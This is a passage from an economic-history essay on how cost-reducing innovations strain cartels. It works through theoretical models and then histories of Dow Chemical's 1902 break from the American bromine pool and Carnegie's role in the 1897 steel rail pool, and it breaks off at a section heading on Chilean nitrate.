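The same calculation applies to a smaller innovation if it ends the cartel, because the firms then earn the same later profits whether or not they cheated beforehand. As in the Cournot example, members have less reason to cheat before the innovation if they expect to agree on new terms afterward, and this is true even when nobody knows which of them will innovate. Suppose both members have costs of 6, a discovery will lower one member's cost to 4, and the members will then give the innovator 60% of the market. After the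 discovery, the innovator and the other member will each earn 160 more per period in the cartel than in a price war. A member that cheats before the discovery gains 200 once, but at a δ of 0.6 it loses later profits worth at least 240 today, so neither member cheats, even if the discovery is certain to come next period.

In *Collusion and Research Joint Ventures*, Miyagiwa (2009) models firms that collude on sales while racing to make a discovery whose timing is uncertain. He finds that the race destabilises collusion both before and after the discovery, because the discovery leaves the firms unequal.

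### Sharing or licensing the discovery

Miyagiwa finds that collusion becomes easier if the firms do the research together and share the result, because they stay equal and their total profit rises. In the fixed-demand example, a shared process would lower both firms' costs to 4. Each would earn 300 per period in the cartel and nothing in a price war. The critical discount factor would return to 0.50 because neither firm would have a cost lead. The extra profit would not affect it, because the gain from cheating would grow in the same proportion.

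Firms can agree to share a discovery more easily before it is made than after. Beforehand, each firm gives up only a chance of getting ahead, whereas afterwards the winner must give up a lead that would earn it 200 per period in a price war and trust the cartel to last. Miyagiwa also notes that the economy as a whole may gain from joint research even though it helps the firms collude. An earlier version of his paper, *Collusion and Research Joint Ventures* (2007), adds that this gain is less likely if the cost reduction is large. One possible reason is that, without joint research, a large lead would have broken the cartel and brought prices down.

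Miyagiwa also examines the conditions for collusion if the winner licenses its process to the others. The fixed-demand example suggests that one kind of licence would remove the problem entirely. Suppose the innovator, with a cost of 4, lets its partner use the process for a royalty of 2 per unit. The partner's cost including the royalty is still 6. The innovator saves 2 on every unit it makes and collects 2 on every unit its partner makes, so it earns 200 more than before the discovery in every case: 400 instead of 200 in the cartel, 600 instead of 400 when it cheats, and 200 instead of nothing in a price war. Because the gain is always the same, it has no effect on whether cheating pays, and the critical discount factor returns to 1/2.

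The royalty protects the innovator's cost lead if a price war breaks out, so the innovator doesn't have to trust the cartel as it would if it gave the process away. But it needs a court that will enforce the licence, and it has to know how much its partner sells. The licence also works less well if buyers take more at lower prices, because the innovator would then earn more from its lead during a price war than in the cartel. The threat of a price war would again deter it somewhat less.

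Some evidence suggests that firms use joint research to collude. *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014) uses American data on research joint ventures and treats a fall in the participants' market share as a sign of collusion, since firms that hold back output lose sales to others. It finds such evidence for large networks of direct competitors. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* examines a policy change that affected firms' potential gains from colluding through a joint venture, but not those from the research. After the change, the probability of joining one fell by an average of 30%. Both results fit Miyagiwa's argument, but they would also fit a simpler one, that joint ventures help firms collude by giving rivals a reason to meet and exchange information.

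### Punishing the innovator more harshly

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that the price in a price war falls only to just below the high-cost firm's cost. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) instead lets the members choose the harshest punishment they could credibly carry out, and reaches a much less pessimistic result.

If the innovator cheats, its partner sets its price at the innovator's cost and keeps it there. The innovator cannot sell at a higher price, so it earns nothing from then on, just like a cheating firm without a cost lead. The partner's price is below its own cost, but it loses no money as long as the innovator matches the price and serves all the buyers. Because either firm would earn nothing after cheating, the critical discount factor for two firms with equal shares is again 1/2. This holds for any cost lead that is not drastic.

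Miklós-Thal discusses a weak point in the threat. In the fixed-demand example, the threat requires the partner, whose cost is 6, to quote a price of 4. The innovator earns nothing whether or not it matches that price. If the innovator asks for slightly more, all the buyers go to the partner, which then loses about 200 per period. The partner would never do worse in that period by quoting 6, and would sometimes do better. Economists call a choice like quoting 4 weakly dominated, and commonly dismiss predictions that depend on one.

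She offers two ways round this. If there are at least three firms, the others can take turns holding the innovator's price down, so no firm has to quote below its cost in every period. If there are only two, the punishment can be short and severe, followed by a return to collusion as the reward for carrying it out. The second method requires firms patient enough to collude at all. In the example, if δ is 0.9 and the innovator's cost is 4, four periods without profit followed by a return to equal shares would cost the innovator slightly more than an endless price war at a price just under 6.

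Firms sometimes aim a punishment at one rival. Ivaldi and colleagues mention the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company's ships. The bromine distributors' stocks could have served a similar purpose against a low-cost producer. A distributor can dump bromine it already holds without making more at a loss, although the threat lasts only until the stocks run out.

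Even if the threat is believable, it may hold the innovator in an agreement that doesn't benefit it. In the earlier example with costs of 20 and 40, Firm 1's monopoly price is 60 and Firm 2's is 70, and without side payments the two can get the most from their cartel only at a price in between. Any such price gives Firm 1 an additional reason to cheat, since it can take Firm 2's customers and also move to the price it prefers. Miklós-Thal shows that this kind of collusion is harder to sustain than collusion between firms with equal costs. In the example, however, the critical discount factor rises only from 0.50 to about 0.51, at a price of about 66 and nearly equal market shares.

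Under that arrangement, however, Firm 1 would earn about 790 per period, compared with 1,200 if the firms competed on price. It would stay in the cartel only for fear of earning nothing. Miklós-Thal accepts that some members may be "locked" into collusion that pays them less than competition would. Her result shows that the members could deter an innovator from leaving, but not why the innovator would agree to such terms. To earn 1,200 inside the cartel without side payments, Firm 1 would need about three quarters of the market, and Firm 2 would then need a discount factor of about 0.75 to accept the rest.

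Side payments reverse the usual effect of a cost lead. If the innovator makes everything and pays its partner to stay idle, the partner shares the profits of the cheaper process as long as it complies, but has to produce at its own higher cost if it cheats. A larger cost lead therefore gives the partner less reason to cheat, and Miklós-Thal finds that unequal firms can collude more easily than equal ones. She mentions dairies in Florida that paid others not to bid for school milk contracts. In the New York trash haulers' cartel, an undercover detective posing as an executive paid more than $790,000 in dues and compensation to other haulers.

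The table below applies both kinds of punishment to the fixed-demand example, with costs of 4 and 6.

| δ* when the innovator's cost is 4 and its partner's is 6 | Equal shares | Adjusted shares | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war at just under 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Punishment that leaves the innovator nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With an ordinary price war and side payments, the threshold in this example stays at 0.50 however large the cost lead is. The innovator has less to fear from a war, but its partner has less to gain by cheating, and the two effects cancel out exactly. The difference between the rows depends on whether the innovator believes a high-cost rival would risk selling at a loss to punish it.

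The other members may also choose not to punish an innovator that leaves, and go on colluding without it. In *On the Difficulty of Collusion*, Cheikbossian and Mahenc study a group of identical firms facing a more efficient outsider that maximizes its profit in each period. They find that the group can collude more easily if it is small or if its cost disadvantage is slight. A large breakthrough therefore makes it harder for the remaining members to keep colluding.

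### Agreeing only on a minimum price

Cartel members with very different costs could also agree only on a minimum price, leaving each firm free to charge more. *Heterogeneous firms can always collude on a minimum price* (Harrington, 2016) proves that, under fairly general conditions, some minimum price raises every firm's profit, however much the firms differ.

A common price may not leave every cartel member better off than competition would. Harrington cites work by Goto and Iizuka on medical providers that tried to coordinate the price of flu vaccinations. At every common price, some providers would have earned less than they did in competition. The medical association behind the scheme instead recommended a minimum price of $38. An announced minimum fare was also part of the case that Singapore's competition authority pursued against 16 bus operators and their trade association.

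The following example shows how a minimum price can succeed where a common price fails. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each sells 100 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is the other firm's. The innovator's cost per unit is 10 and its partner's is 40. In open competition, the innovator charges 44 and earns 2,312, while its partner charges 56 and earns 512. If both charged the same price, the innovator could earn at most 2,025, so it would reject any common price.

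Now suppose they agree on a minimum price of 46. The innovator has to raise its price by 2. Its partner already charges more than the minimum, but the innovator's increase makes it profitable for the partner to raise its own price slightly, to 56.50. The innovator earns 2,322 and its partner about 545, so both are better off. Harrington's proof applies the same reasoning to prices that makes small output cuts worthwhile in Cournot competition. The innovator loses almost nothing by raising its own price slightly, and it gains when its rival raises its price in response.

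The agreement is also easy to enforce. The only punishment is a return to open competition, and in the example the innovator keeps to the minimum if its discount factor is at least 0.41. But the innovator gains less than half of 1% from the agreement, and raising the minimum above about 46 would reduce its profit. Harrington proves that a suitable minimum exists, but this doesn't show that the gain would be worth the trouble and legal risk of running a cartel.

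Harrington's result assumes that a firm's profit changes gradually with its price. This doesn't hold for identical products, because a small difference in price can move every buyer. In the fixed-demand example, an innovator with a cost of 1 earns 500 in a price war. With a minimum price above 6, its partner could match its price and take half the market, so the innovator would earn at most 450. Harrington also assumes that every firm makes a profit in open competition, but the high-cost firm in Ivaldi and colleagues' model does not. A minimum price is therefore more promising for services such as vaccinations, where patients may have reasons besides price to choose a provider, than for a bulk chemical such as bromine, where buyers have little reason to pay one producer more than another.

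## Dow Chemical's exit from the American bromine pool in 1902

In the 1880s about a dozen small family firms, most of them near the Ohio River, made salt from brine and extracted bromine as a by-product. Nearly all of it ended up in the United States as potassium bromide, a powder that people took for headaches and nerves. Herbert Dow, a young chemist, found a much cheaper way to make bromine, and from 1894 his company sold through the same channel as the Ohio River firms. It left this pool in 1902, and the arrangement ended within months. Levenstein (1995), in *Mass Production Conquers the Pool*, used the company's records to work out why it cooperated for eight years and then stopped.

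### Two distributors between the producers and the market

The producers had almost no contact with the people who took their product as medicine. They sold liquid bromine to city firms, which converted it into bromide salts and sold these, along with many other drugs, to wholesalers and makers of patent medicines. The two most important firms were Mallinckrodt in St Louis and Powers & Weightman in Philadelphia. The price of bromine fell from $4.50 a pound at the end of the Civil War to 20 cents by 1884, and in 1885 the two firms helped to set up the first lasting pool.

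Under the contracts, a middleman (D. G. Hildt at first, and W. R. Shields from 1892) agreed to buy everything each producer made for five years, and the producer promised to sell to nobody else. The middleman then resold this output to the two distributors, who jointly announced the price of bromide each week in the trade paper. The contracts did not limit how much an Ohio River firm could produce, so the distributors had to take whatever it made. The distributors also had an understanding with the German producers, the only other large source of bromine, that each side would stay out of the other's market.

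Under Shields's pool the price of potassium bromide averaged about 41 cents. Levenstein estimates that a monopolist using the Ohio River process would have charged 39 cents, and that twelve competing firms would have charged about 21. If she is roughly right, the pool was already getting about as much from buyers as any cartel could.

### A cheaper process that few would buy from

Dow used electricity to free the bromine and made it into bromide salts in one continuous process. He did not have to boil out salt that barely paid for itself, or ship liquid bromine in small glass bottles. Potassium bromide cost him about 8 cents a pound, compared with about 16.6 cents by the older method, but his plant had to be at least ten times the size of an Ohio River works to run efficiently.

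This innovation was large but not drastic. Levenstein's estimate of demand implies that buyers would have stopped buying at about 60 cents. If demand was linear, a monopolist with a cost of 8 cents would have charged about 34 cents, and the Ohio River firms could have made money at half that price. Dow therefore had to take their competition into account for as long as they stayed in business.

His more immediate problem was finding customers. Bromide was a bulk chemical, but druggists could not easily check its purity, so they relied on the seller's name. Dow's first company failed in 1891 without selling any bromine. His second, the Midland Chemical Company, offered bromide at about 60% of the market price and still could not sell it. Wholesalers told Dow they had no demand for an unknown brand.

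In December 1892 Shields wrote that he would buy Midland's product on the same terms as everybody else's, provided they could agree on the quantity. He added that he could cancel all his contracts at four months' notice if a new producer made 20,000 pounds of bromine, and that the distributors would not carry on with anyone outside the arrangement. Midland could therefore either join the pool or face a general price war. It held out until 1894, and Dow lost his job as general manager in the meantime. Midland then agreed to sell its entire output to Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, and to make no more than 100,000 pounds a year.

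Levenstein's papers differ on some details. In her 1996 article, she gives the early limits as 150,000 to 200,000 pounds and says that Dow never joined the pool, since it signed directly with the distributors and bypassed Shields. In practice Dow was a member, because it accepted a quota and helped to hold up the pool's price. But it was an unusual member. It already had the cheaper process when it signed, so its quota did not reflect its old costs, as the innovator's did in the worked example. The limit also applied only to Dow, the lowest-cost producer, while the higher-cost producers could sell all they made.

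### What eight years of cooperation paid for

Midland paid its first dividend immediately after signing the agreement, and between 1894 and 1900 it paid between 12% and 40% a year on the par value of its shares. In 1900 it merged into the Dow Chemical Company, which Dow had founded three years earlier, at a valuation of more than three times the capital its shareholders had paid in.

By 1896, Dow's plant could also make more than 350,000 pounds of bromine a year, but its quota was 200,000, according to the 1996 article. With its contract due to expire, the company considered leaving the pool. It also considered buying the Ohio River firms' bromine or paying them to stop making it, much as the innovator pays its partner in the worked example.

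The distributors' stocks put an end to both ideas. Shields said the distributors held about 800,000 pounds of bromine, or roughly 17 months of national output, and he opened his books to one of Midland's backers. Midland's treasurer, B. E. Helman, thought the company would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken, and breath spasmodic". In 1897 Midland signed for another five years at 200,000 pounds.

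Levenstein gives two reasons why the distributors didn't buy all their bromide from the cheapest source. The Ohio River firms would have kept producing for some time, and someone else might have exported their bromine and upset the understanding with the Germans. The distributors also did not want to depend on a single supplier. So even though Dow's lower costs were fairly well known in America, the efficient arrangement was unattractive to the firms that could have brought it about.

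Meanwhile, Dow was becoming harder for the pool to control. In 1900 it built a plant with 20 times the capacity of most Ohio River works. It hired chemists from the Case School in Cleveland, who lowered its costs further, and its bromides became purer than any made before. It also started research on mining salts, water purifiers and dyes. The pool's high prices helped pay for all this, and the company also issued $300,000 in bonds to finance the plant and other investments.

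Dow's dealings with Merck, a New York drug firm, are the best evidence that these years changed its position. In 1897 Midland asked Merck to distribute its bromides. Merck refused, and only small, little-known houses were interested. In March 1902 Merck wrote to ask Dow to come east to discuss bromides. Dow was the low-cost producer both times, but by 1902 distributors also knew that he could now supply large, steady quantities of an unusually pure product.

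### The break and the price wars

That spring Dow signed contracts with Merck and with Rosengarten & Sons, an old Philadelphia drug firm. He began supplying them in August, when his contract with the pool's distributors ran out. Shields's contracts with the Ohio River producers expired in October, and nobody renewed them.

Dow did not mean to start a price war. Company minutes from May 1902 record that he had picked Rosengarten partly because he expected it not to cut prices. Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman assumed he was about to undercut them, so they cut their own prices first. The published price fell from 44 cents to 25 cents in six weeks. *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (Levenstein 1997) puts the fall at 32% in a single month after adjusting for the general level of chemical prices. The price stopped falling when Dow and Mallinckrodt exchanged letters promising not to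 undercut the price in the trade paper. In 1903 Dow tried to raise his price and the old distributors refused to follow, which led to another 21 weeks of conflicting quotations.

Dow's departure ended the pool and lowered the price, but the firms still colluded between these quarrels. Under their informal understanding, the price averaged about 29 cents, 10 cents less than under the two pools but still well above Levenstein's estimate for open competition.

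The much deeper fall in 1905 came after Dow broke a different agreement, and because of it. The head of the German producers' combine visited Dow in August 1902, and by October the two sides had agreed in writing to keep their potassium bromide out of each other's territory. Dow soon began exporting in secret. His product could now meet European purity standards, and the trade was profitable. According to ICIS's *Herbert Dow, founder of Dow Chemical, took on competitors* (2008), the German producers had tried to deter him by threatening to flood the American market.

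The German producers first lowered the European price to 27 cents a pound, thinking that Dow's costs were about 25. A year later his exports were still growing, so they tried to drive him out of Europe by offering bromide in New York at 15 cents, half the going price. After paying 7 cents in import duty, they had at most 8 cents a pound to cover everything else. Dow's costs were 8 cents, so he could still make about 7 cents a pound at the New York price.

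Dow avoided selling at that price when he could. The company withdrew from the American market, stored its powder and enlarged the plant that made it into crystals for Europe, where prices were higher. According to a popular account by the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, Dow also bought up the cheap German bromide in America and resold it in Europe for 27 cents. The account quotes him as saying that the German producers quarrelled over which of them should supply the American market. That would be a natural weak point in such a campaign, because a cartel that sells cheaply to punish a rival has to decide which members will bear the cost.

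The war lasted 201 weeks, and Dow's representatives crossed the Atlantic three times to negotiate an end to it. Levenstein classes it as a bargaining war, like the one in 1891. The Germans had been reluctant to believe that Dow was a low-cost producer, but several years of low prices convinced them. They also followed a rule that was new to Dow, under which a firm was entitled to keep in the truce whatever market share it could win in a fight. This gave firms a reason to keep cutting prices.

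In November 1908 the two sides divided the world market. The Germans left North America, and Dow left Europe in return for up to $32,000 a year. Dow later accepted a guaranteed third of sales everywhere else. The new agreement also dealt better with suspected cheating. The firms used chemical analysis to trace stray bromide to its likely producer and transferred money between bank accounts as compensation. As a result, they never had to make the price cuts their contract provided for.

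By the start of 1908, Dow was the only American firm still producing bromine. It kept the price at about 19 cents for a year and a half after the peace, too low for the Ohio River firms to sell at a profit. In December 1909 Dow warned the Germans against going above 21 cents, because a firm on the Ohio had just begun to make potassium bromide. In May 1910 Dow contracted to buy the whole output of all but one of the Ohio River producers. The price rose from 19 cents to 39 over the next four years. Dow's cost advantage was not drastic, so it could not charge a monopoly price until it controlled what its rivals sold.

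| Year | Average price of potassium bromide (cents per pound) | American bromine output (thousand pounds) | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 46.0 | 552 | Last full year of the pool |
| 1902 | 42.3 | 514 | Dow leaves; six-week price war |
| 1903 | 26.3 | 599 | Distributors refuse to follow Dow's price rise |
| 1904 | 30.0 | 897 | Informal cooperation |
| 1905 | 15.0 | 1,193 | German producers halve the American price |
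| 1907 | 14.0 | 1,379 | Price war continues |
| 1908 | 10.0 | 1,056 | Agreement with the Germans in November |
| 1909 | 19.0 | 570 | Dow holds the price down at home |
| 1910 | 20.6 | 245 | Dow contracts for the Ohio River firms' output |
| 1912 | 33.3 | 647 | Agreement with the Germans in force |
| 1914 | 51.4 | 577 | Outbreak of the First World War |

These are the yearly figures in Levenstein's 1995 paper. The output figures confirm that the competition was real, since production nearly trebled between 1902 and 1907 and then fell by more than half within two years, once the producers had agreed to stop fighting. The 1908 average price of 10.0 cents contradicts the 1996 article, which gives 13 cents as the lowest price of the whole price war. The 1914 price of 51.4 cents is partly due to the First World War. In August 1914 Dow raised his price without telling the Germans and offered bromide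 to British firms, since his partners could no longer punish him for it.

### Would a larger quota have kept Dow in?

Dow had a small quota and a cheap process, but a wish to produce more only partly explains why he left. According to the 1995 paper's figures, his quota had already risen to 225,000 pounds by 1902. Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman were asking him to renew, and Levenstein thinks he could have had a further increase if he had agreed.

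Dow himself made an estimate of what staying would have been worth. In December 1907, almost three years into the German price war, he defended the break in a letter to his board. Through the old distributors, he wrote, the company might have sold as much as 500,000 pounds at 24 cents. Outside the pool it was selling about a million pounds a year, and the American price had averaged about 15 cents since 1905. If each pound cost 8 cents to make in either case, the yearly profits would be:

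- inside the pool, 500,000 × (24 − 8) cents = $80,000;
- outside it, 1,000,000 × (15 − 8) cents = $70,000.

This arithmetic is rough and could easily come out the other way. Unit costs in such a plant probably fell as output rose, and if they were below 6 cents a pound at both levels of output, leaving would have paid better. Some of the million pounds also went to Europe at higher prices. But the company now had a sales office to run, and it received only a percentage of the price on what it sold through Rosengarten. The 24 cents and the 500,000 pounds are one man's guess, made five years after the pool ended. Still, it is hard to find a large gain from leaving in these figures, at least by 1907.

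At 24 cents a pound, the old quota of 225,000 pounds would have earned the company a profit of $36,000, about half of what it seems to have made outside the pool. To match that, the distributors would have had to pay about 39 cents a pound. So Dow had outgrown his quota, as the theory predicts for a member with much lower costs, but this doesn't explain why he turned down a bigger one.

His own explanation in the letter is that staying would have meant playing "second fiddle" to the distributors. In an earlier letter, from 1905, he was pleased that the company had many customers of its own and no longer depended on "the fickleness of two or three people". This was no doubt partly pride, but there was also a commercial reason, since a firm that never meets its customers cannot learn what else they might buy. After the break the company sold bromates to gold mines, made a finer grain of bromide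 for the manufacturer of Bromo-Seltzer, and worked with Kodak on film.

Both letters date from a long price war that Dow had to justify to his colleagues, so they may make the decision look more far-sighted than it was. Their account does get some independent support from the company's bleach business. In September 1901, a year before the break, the company's president was already trying to change the terms with the bleach distributor so that the company would know where its goods went.

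Dow's desire for his own customers was also connected to his cheaper process. Levenstein argues that mass production made it worthwhile for a producer to do its own selling, because a sales force is largely a fixed cost and an Ohio River firm sold too little to support one. On her account, the process weakened the pool by making Dow want to produce more than his quota and by eventually letting him do without the distributors, whose services had been the main reason for any producer to stay. The quota models in the preceding sections capture only the first of these effects.

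Her account also explains why Dow did not leave earlier. He already had a cost advantage in 1894 and 1897 but signed both times, so low costs alone were not enough. A new producer joins because it needs the distributors' name and the cartel's price. It then uses the profits to improve its process and build a reputation, and leaves when it can manage without them. The expiry of the five-year contract determined the month of Dow's exit, but the company left in 1902 rather than 1897 because it had grown.

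The distributors thus helped finance the firm that broke their pool. Cooperating with Dow may not have been a mistake, since it gave them eight more years of high prices and the alternative in 1894 was a price war with a lower-cost producer. Their side is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from Dow's own files.

### The same firms in salt, and the same process in bleach

The Ohio River bromine producers also tried to fix the price of salt, with very little success. Levenstein counts at least 14 American salt pools between 1817 and 1898, all of which she says broke down within a year or two. No major invention caused these failures, as Ohio's salt producers were using essentially the same methods in the early twentieth century as before the Civil War. Some pools promised members a high price without limiting output and went bankrupt as unsold salt piled up. In others, members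 sold salt outside the pool. Whenever the price rose, somebody opened a new works, often further west, where the brine was richer. Between 1882 and 1905, the price fell from 67 cents a barrel to 23.

Levenstein attributes much of the contrast between the salt and bromine pools to distribution. Anyone could judge the quality of salt, buyers were everywhere, and a local dealer served them as well as a national one could, so a salt pool offered producers little they could not get elsewhere. Bromine producers, however, needed Mallinckrodt's reputation. But salt was also easier to start producing (Michigan's sawmills made it to get rid of scrap wood), so the comparison does not show how much of the bromine pools' success was due to the distributors. Without barriers of some kind, the same producers could not hold a cartel together even when nobody's technology changed, so the 17 years of the bromine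 pools need explaining as much as their end.

In bleach, several firms adopted electrolysis at about the same time, using electricity to get chlorine from brine. Until 1897 Americans imported all their bleach from Britain, and a single company, United Alkali, had controlled the trade since a merger in 1891. Dow and the Mathieson Alkali Company both started production in 1897. Over the next decade or so Pennsylvania Salt and the forerunner of Hooker Chemical joined them, and United Alkali built its own electrolytic plant in America. Explosions destroyed three of the early plants.

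As in bromine, distributors tried to limit competition in bleach. At least one agreement divided up sales for 1904 and 1905, and Dow's distributor, Edward Hill's Son & Company, was to carry it out. Hill had once represented United Alkali and was confident of reaching terms with it. But when United Alkali quoted low prices, Hill sold all of Dow's bleach for the coming year very cheaply, and United Alkali then raised its price again. Dow dropped Hill in 1904 and set up a sales office. As more producers entered the market, they could no longer sustain formal collusion.

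Going from one seller to five would strain any agreement. In the simple model from the opening section, the critical discount factor for five equal firms is 0.8. Each of the newcomers also had an expensive plant to keep busy. Levenstein compares bleach with tinplate, wire nails and newsprint, industries in which Naomi Lamoreaux, another economic historian, found that collusion became unworkable when several mass producers entered at once. In bleach, the new process and the extra sellers arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. But no bleach firm had the lead that let Dow rebuild a bromine cartel on his own terms.

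Bleach prices nevertheless fell much less than the price of potassium bromide. Bleach went from $1.75 per hundred pounds in 1901 to $1.50 in 1911, while potassium bromide lost two thirds of its price in the four years after 1901. Dow also found that it could reach informal understandings without going through a distributor. In 1909 its sales manager reported that competition was stronger than before, but the company had held its prices west of Cleveland and was working "harmoniously" with Pennsylvania Salt.

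## Steel rails, nitrate, bottles and sulphur: other industry histories

Levenstein could follow Dow's departure from the bromine pool through the company's own letters and minutes, which is possible in few other cases. Steel rails, Chilean nitrate, bottles and sulphur each had a cartel and a producer whose costs fell sharply, but it is harder to find out what each producer wanted. The opening section's test still applies: the innovation must have come first, the innovator must have complained or left, and no other explanation may fit the timing as well.

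### Carnegie and the rail pool

Andrew Carnegie's Edgar Thomson works, near Pittsburgh, rolled its first steel rails in 1875, and four years later it made about an eighth of the American total. One firm's rails were much like another's, so every firm had to match the lowest price quoted. Lamoreaux explains in *The Competitive Behavior of Small Versus Large Firms* why such firms were so keen on pools. A large part of a mill's costs, such as interest and salaries, stayed the same however little it made. When the price fell below total cost, a mill lost less by cutting the price again and running full than by leaving its plant idle. Three makers of iron beams wrote in 1888 that competition was keenest when the price was slightly above the cost of materials, labour and fuel, because each firm was then fighting to reduce a loss it could not avoid.

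The rail pool prevented this kind of fight remarkably well. Its price was $30 a ton in the early 1890s. After the Panic of 1893 began a long depression, the members lowered the price in steps to $22, then raised it to $28 in 1895. They never took more than two months to reach a new price, and they kept each one for at least six months. Makers of wire nails and tinplate tried to do the same, but the nail pool collapsed in late 1896 and the tinplate makers never managed even a brief respite. The rail makers held their $28 price for at least 16 months, until shortly before the pool broke up in February 1897.

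Carnegie's costs had fallen far by then. Most of the figures come from *The Inside History of the Carnegie Steel Company* (Bridge, 1903). James Howard Bridge had once helped Carnegie with his writing, but his book sides with Henry Clay Frick, the partner who ran the company for most of the 1890s and later fell out with Carnegie. According to Bridge, a ton of rails cost the company only $12 by 1897. He also says that Illinois Steel, the chief competitor, lost more than $1 million in a year when Carnegie's firm made over $4 million, and that the next year Illinois Steel earned $360,000 and Carnegie's firm over $5 million. Judging by Bridge's list of profits, these years were 1894 and 1895, so Illinois Steel was barely making money even with the pool's help.

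Charles Schwab, the company's president, also put the cost of rails below $12, in a letter of May 1899 that Bridge reprints. Schwab was helping to sell the company at the time, so he had good reason to present it favorably. There is no comparable figure for the other American mills, so the size of Carnegie's cost advantage in rails is uncertain, though the profits leave little doubt that he had one.

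Carnegie's lead came from several changes rather than a single invention. After defeating the union in the Homestead strike of 1892, the company got the full benefit of its labour-saving machinery. One manager rearranged the crews so that the works could make the same amount with 1,500 fewer men. The company also ran its blast furnaces harder than most, and it was buying into ore, coke and railways. Its steel output rose from 863,000 tons in 1893 to nearly 1.4 million in 1896. All this happened while the pool was working well. Carnegie's costs had been falling for so long before the pool broke down that they can't explain why it ended in the month it did.

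### Who broke the pool?

Carnegie had asked for a larger share before. His biographers describe a meeting in the 1870s at which the other rail makers offered his new mill the smallest share. He demanded one equal to the largest and threatened to undersell them all if they refused. His company later dealt directly with its biggest rival, the Illinois Steel Company. In a letter to that company's president, Frick set out an agreement to divide the rail business between it and the Carnegie firms for two years.

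The evidence for February 1897 is much thinner, and it points to another firm. According to the archive's summary of a letter dated 6 February, Frick wrote to Carnegie that a Mr. Scranton had been told to withdraw from the association, and that this had dissolved the pool. He was presumably Walter Scranton of the Lackawanna company, a rail maker in eastern Pennsylvania. It is unclear who told him to withdraw, or why. Carnegie's firm may have provoked the withdrawal by asking for more, or Scranton's may have had its own grievance. Either way, the member that formally left was not the one with the lowest known costs, so the case fails the second part of the test unless better evidence turns up.

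A large contract for iron ore complicates the timing. John D. Rockefeller had leased mines on the Mesabi range in Minnesota to the Carnegie company, which would ship the ore on his railway and lake steamers. *A Brighter Outlook For the Vessels*, published in Marine Review on 25 February 1897, gives some of the terms. The railway rate was practically fixed at 80 cents a ton, because any reduction would raise the royalty on the ore by the same amount. The lake rate would be agreed each season or, failing that, set at the season's average. *Iron Age* had reported a week earlier that the lake rate could never exceed 70 cents, but Marine Review corrected this, saying that 70 cents was only a provisional payment. So the contract gave Carnegie no special bargain on transport, and any saving must have come mainly from what he paid for the ore.

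This ore could not have lowered Carnegie's costs before the pool broke, because the new shipping season on the lakes had not opened. The contract could still have mattered if the other rail makers expected his costs to fall further. In the earlier Cournot example, the firm that is about to fall behind cheats before the new process arrives if it sees no prospect of a new deal. A weaker eastern mill withdrawing just as news of the ore contract was coming out would fit that pattern, but nothing in the record shows that Scranton was thinking about ore.

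The same contract badly strained another cartel, the pool of mine owners around Lake Superior. Nobody in that pool had found a cheaper process, but one member's loss of a large customer to another was enough to cause the strain. The Minnesota Iron Company complained that Rockefeller had not acted entirely in good faith, because his contract shut it out of a large sale and deprived its railway of the traffic. Rockefeller's representative offered the company concessions and was ready to carry on for another year. He also offered to buy the whole output of another mine whose owners wanted a lower price. The pool's members adjourned with wide differences, and most observers expected the pool to lapse.

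The depression explains the rail pool's collapse less well than it seems to. Lamoreaux attributes the failures in nails and tinplate to falling demand combined with too many new mills, built in the boom of the early 1890s. The rail pool came through the worst of the slump and then raised its price. But Marine Review reported heavy orders for rails within weeks of the break, so railways had perhaps been putting off purchases at $28. If so, the pool's members were dividing a shrinking amount of business, which would strain any pool, whatever its members' costs.

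### What Carnegie gained

If Carnegie did want the pool to end, it was probably not for the immediate profit on rails. At a price of $28 and a cost of $12, he made $16 a ton. Schwab gave $16.50 as the lowest average price the company had ever received, which would have left only $4.50 a ton. At that price, the company would have had to sell more than three and a half times as many rails to make the same money. Its total steel output rose by 23% in 1897 and by 29% in 1898. Its total profits rose from $6 million to $11.5 million over those two years, but they included profits on plates, beams and billets, and Bridge does not separate the profit on rails.

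The low prices make more sense if Carnegie had a longer-term aim. In November 1899 Frick complained in the company's records that Carnegie had insisted in autumn 1898, against nearly all his partners, on selling rails far ahead at $16 and $17. According to Frick, Carnegie said he wanted to break up the eastern rail companies. Frick was in a bitter quarrel with Carnegie at the time, but he was writing for colleagues who had been there, and he mentioned this reason in Carnegie's favour. The policy was also expensive, because the market price had since risen almost $8 above what the company would receive. This is decent evidence that Carnegie wanted to drive out weaker rivals in 1898, but it doesn't show what he wanted in February 1897.

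Another document in Bridge's book suggests that the biggest firms were soon cooperating again. At a meeting in January 1899, Carnegie's managers looked at a list of rail orders since 18 November 1898:

- Illinois Steel, 378,713 tons;
- Carnegie, 372,623 tons;
- Cambria, 65,266 tons;
- Colorado, 20,698 tons.

A company does not normally know its competitors' orders to the ton. The figures look like the sales reports that cartel members send one another, and a new understanding may have begun on 18 November. The two leaders had almost equal shares, about 45% each, and the table includes none of the eastern mills. This is only a guess from one table, but if it is right, the innovator and its strongest rival had rebuilt the cartel in less than two years and left out the high-cost members.

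Mergers then put most branches of steelmaking under a few large companies between 1898 and 1900. According to the government's 1911 petition, *United States of America vs. United States Steel Corporation and Others* (Vreeland, Wickersham and Dickinson), Carnegie made about 18% of the country's steel ingots by 1900, and Federal Steel, which had absorbed Illinois Steel and the Minnesota Iron Company, made about 15%. The petition opened the government's case against the companies, and it describes almost everything as a conspiracy. In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan bought Carnegie's company for $480 million to create United States Steel (Yearley, 2023, *Morgan Assembles the World's Largest Corporation*).

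The price Morgan paid can be explained without assuming that he was paying to stop Carnegie from starting another price war. It was about 12 times the steel company's profit for 1900, whereas in January 1899 the partners had asked $250 million, nearly 22 times the previous year's profit. In *Testimony of John W. Gates*, ten years after the sale, a congressman asked whether Carnegie's attitude had threatened a second collapse of prices, but this was a leading question and isn't evidence that Morgan paid for that reason.

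Carnegie's cost advantage explains why he had little fear of a price war. It may also explain why the pool's old terms no longer suited every member. Whether it explains the pool's breakup depends on why Scranton withdrew.

### The Guggenheims in Chile

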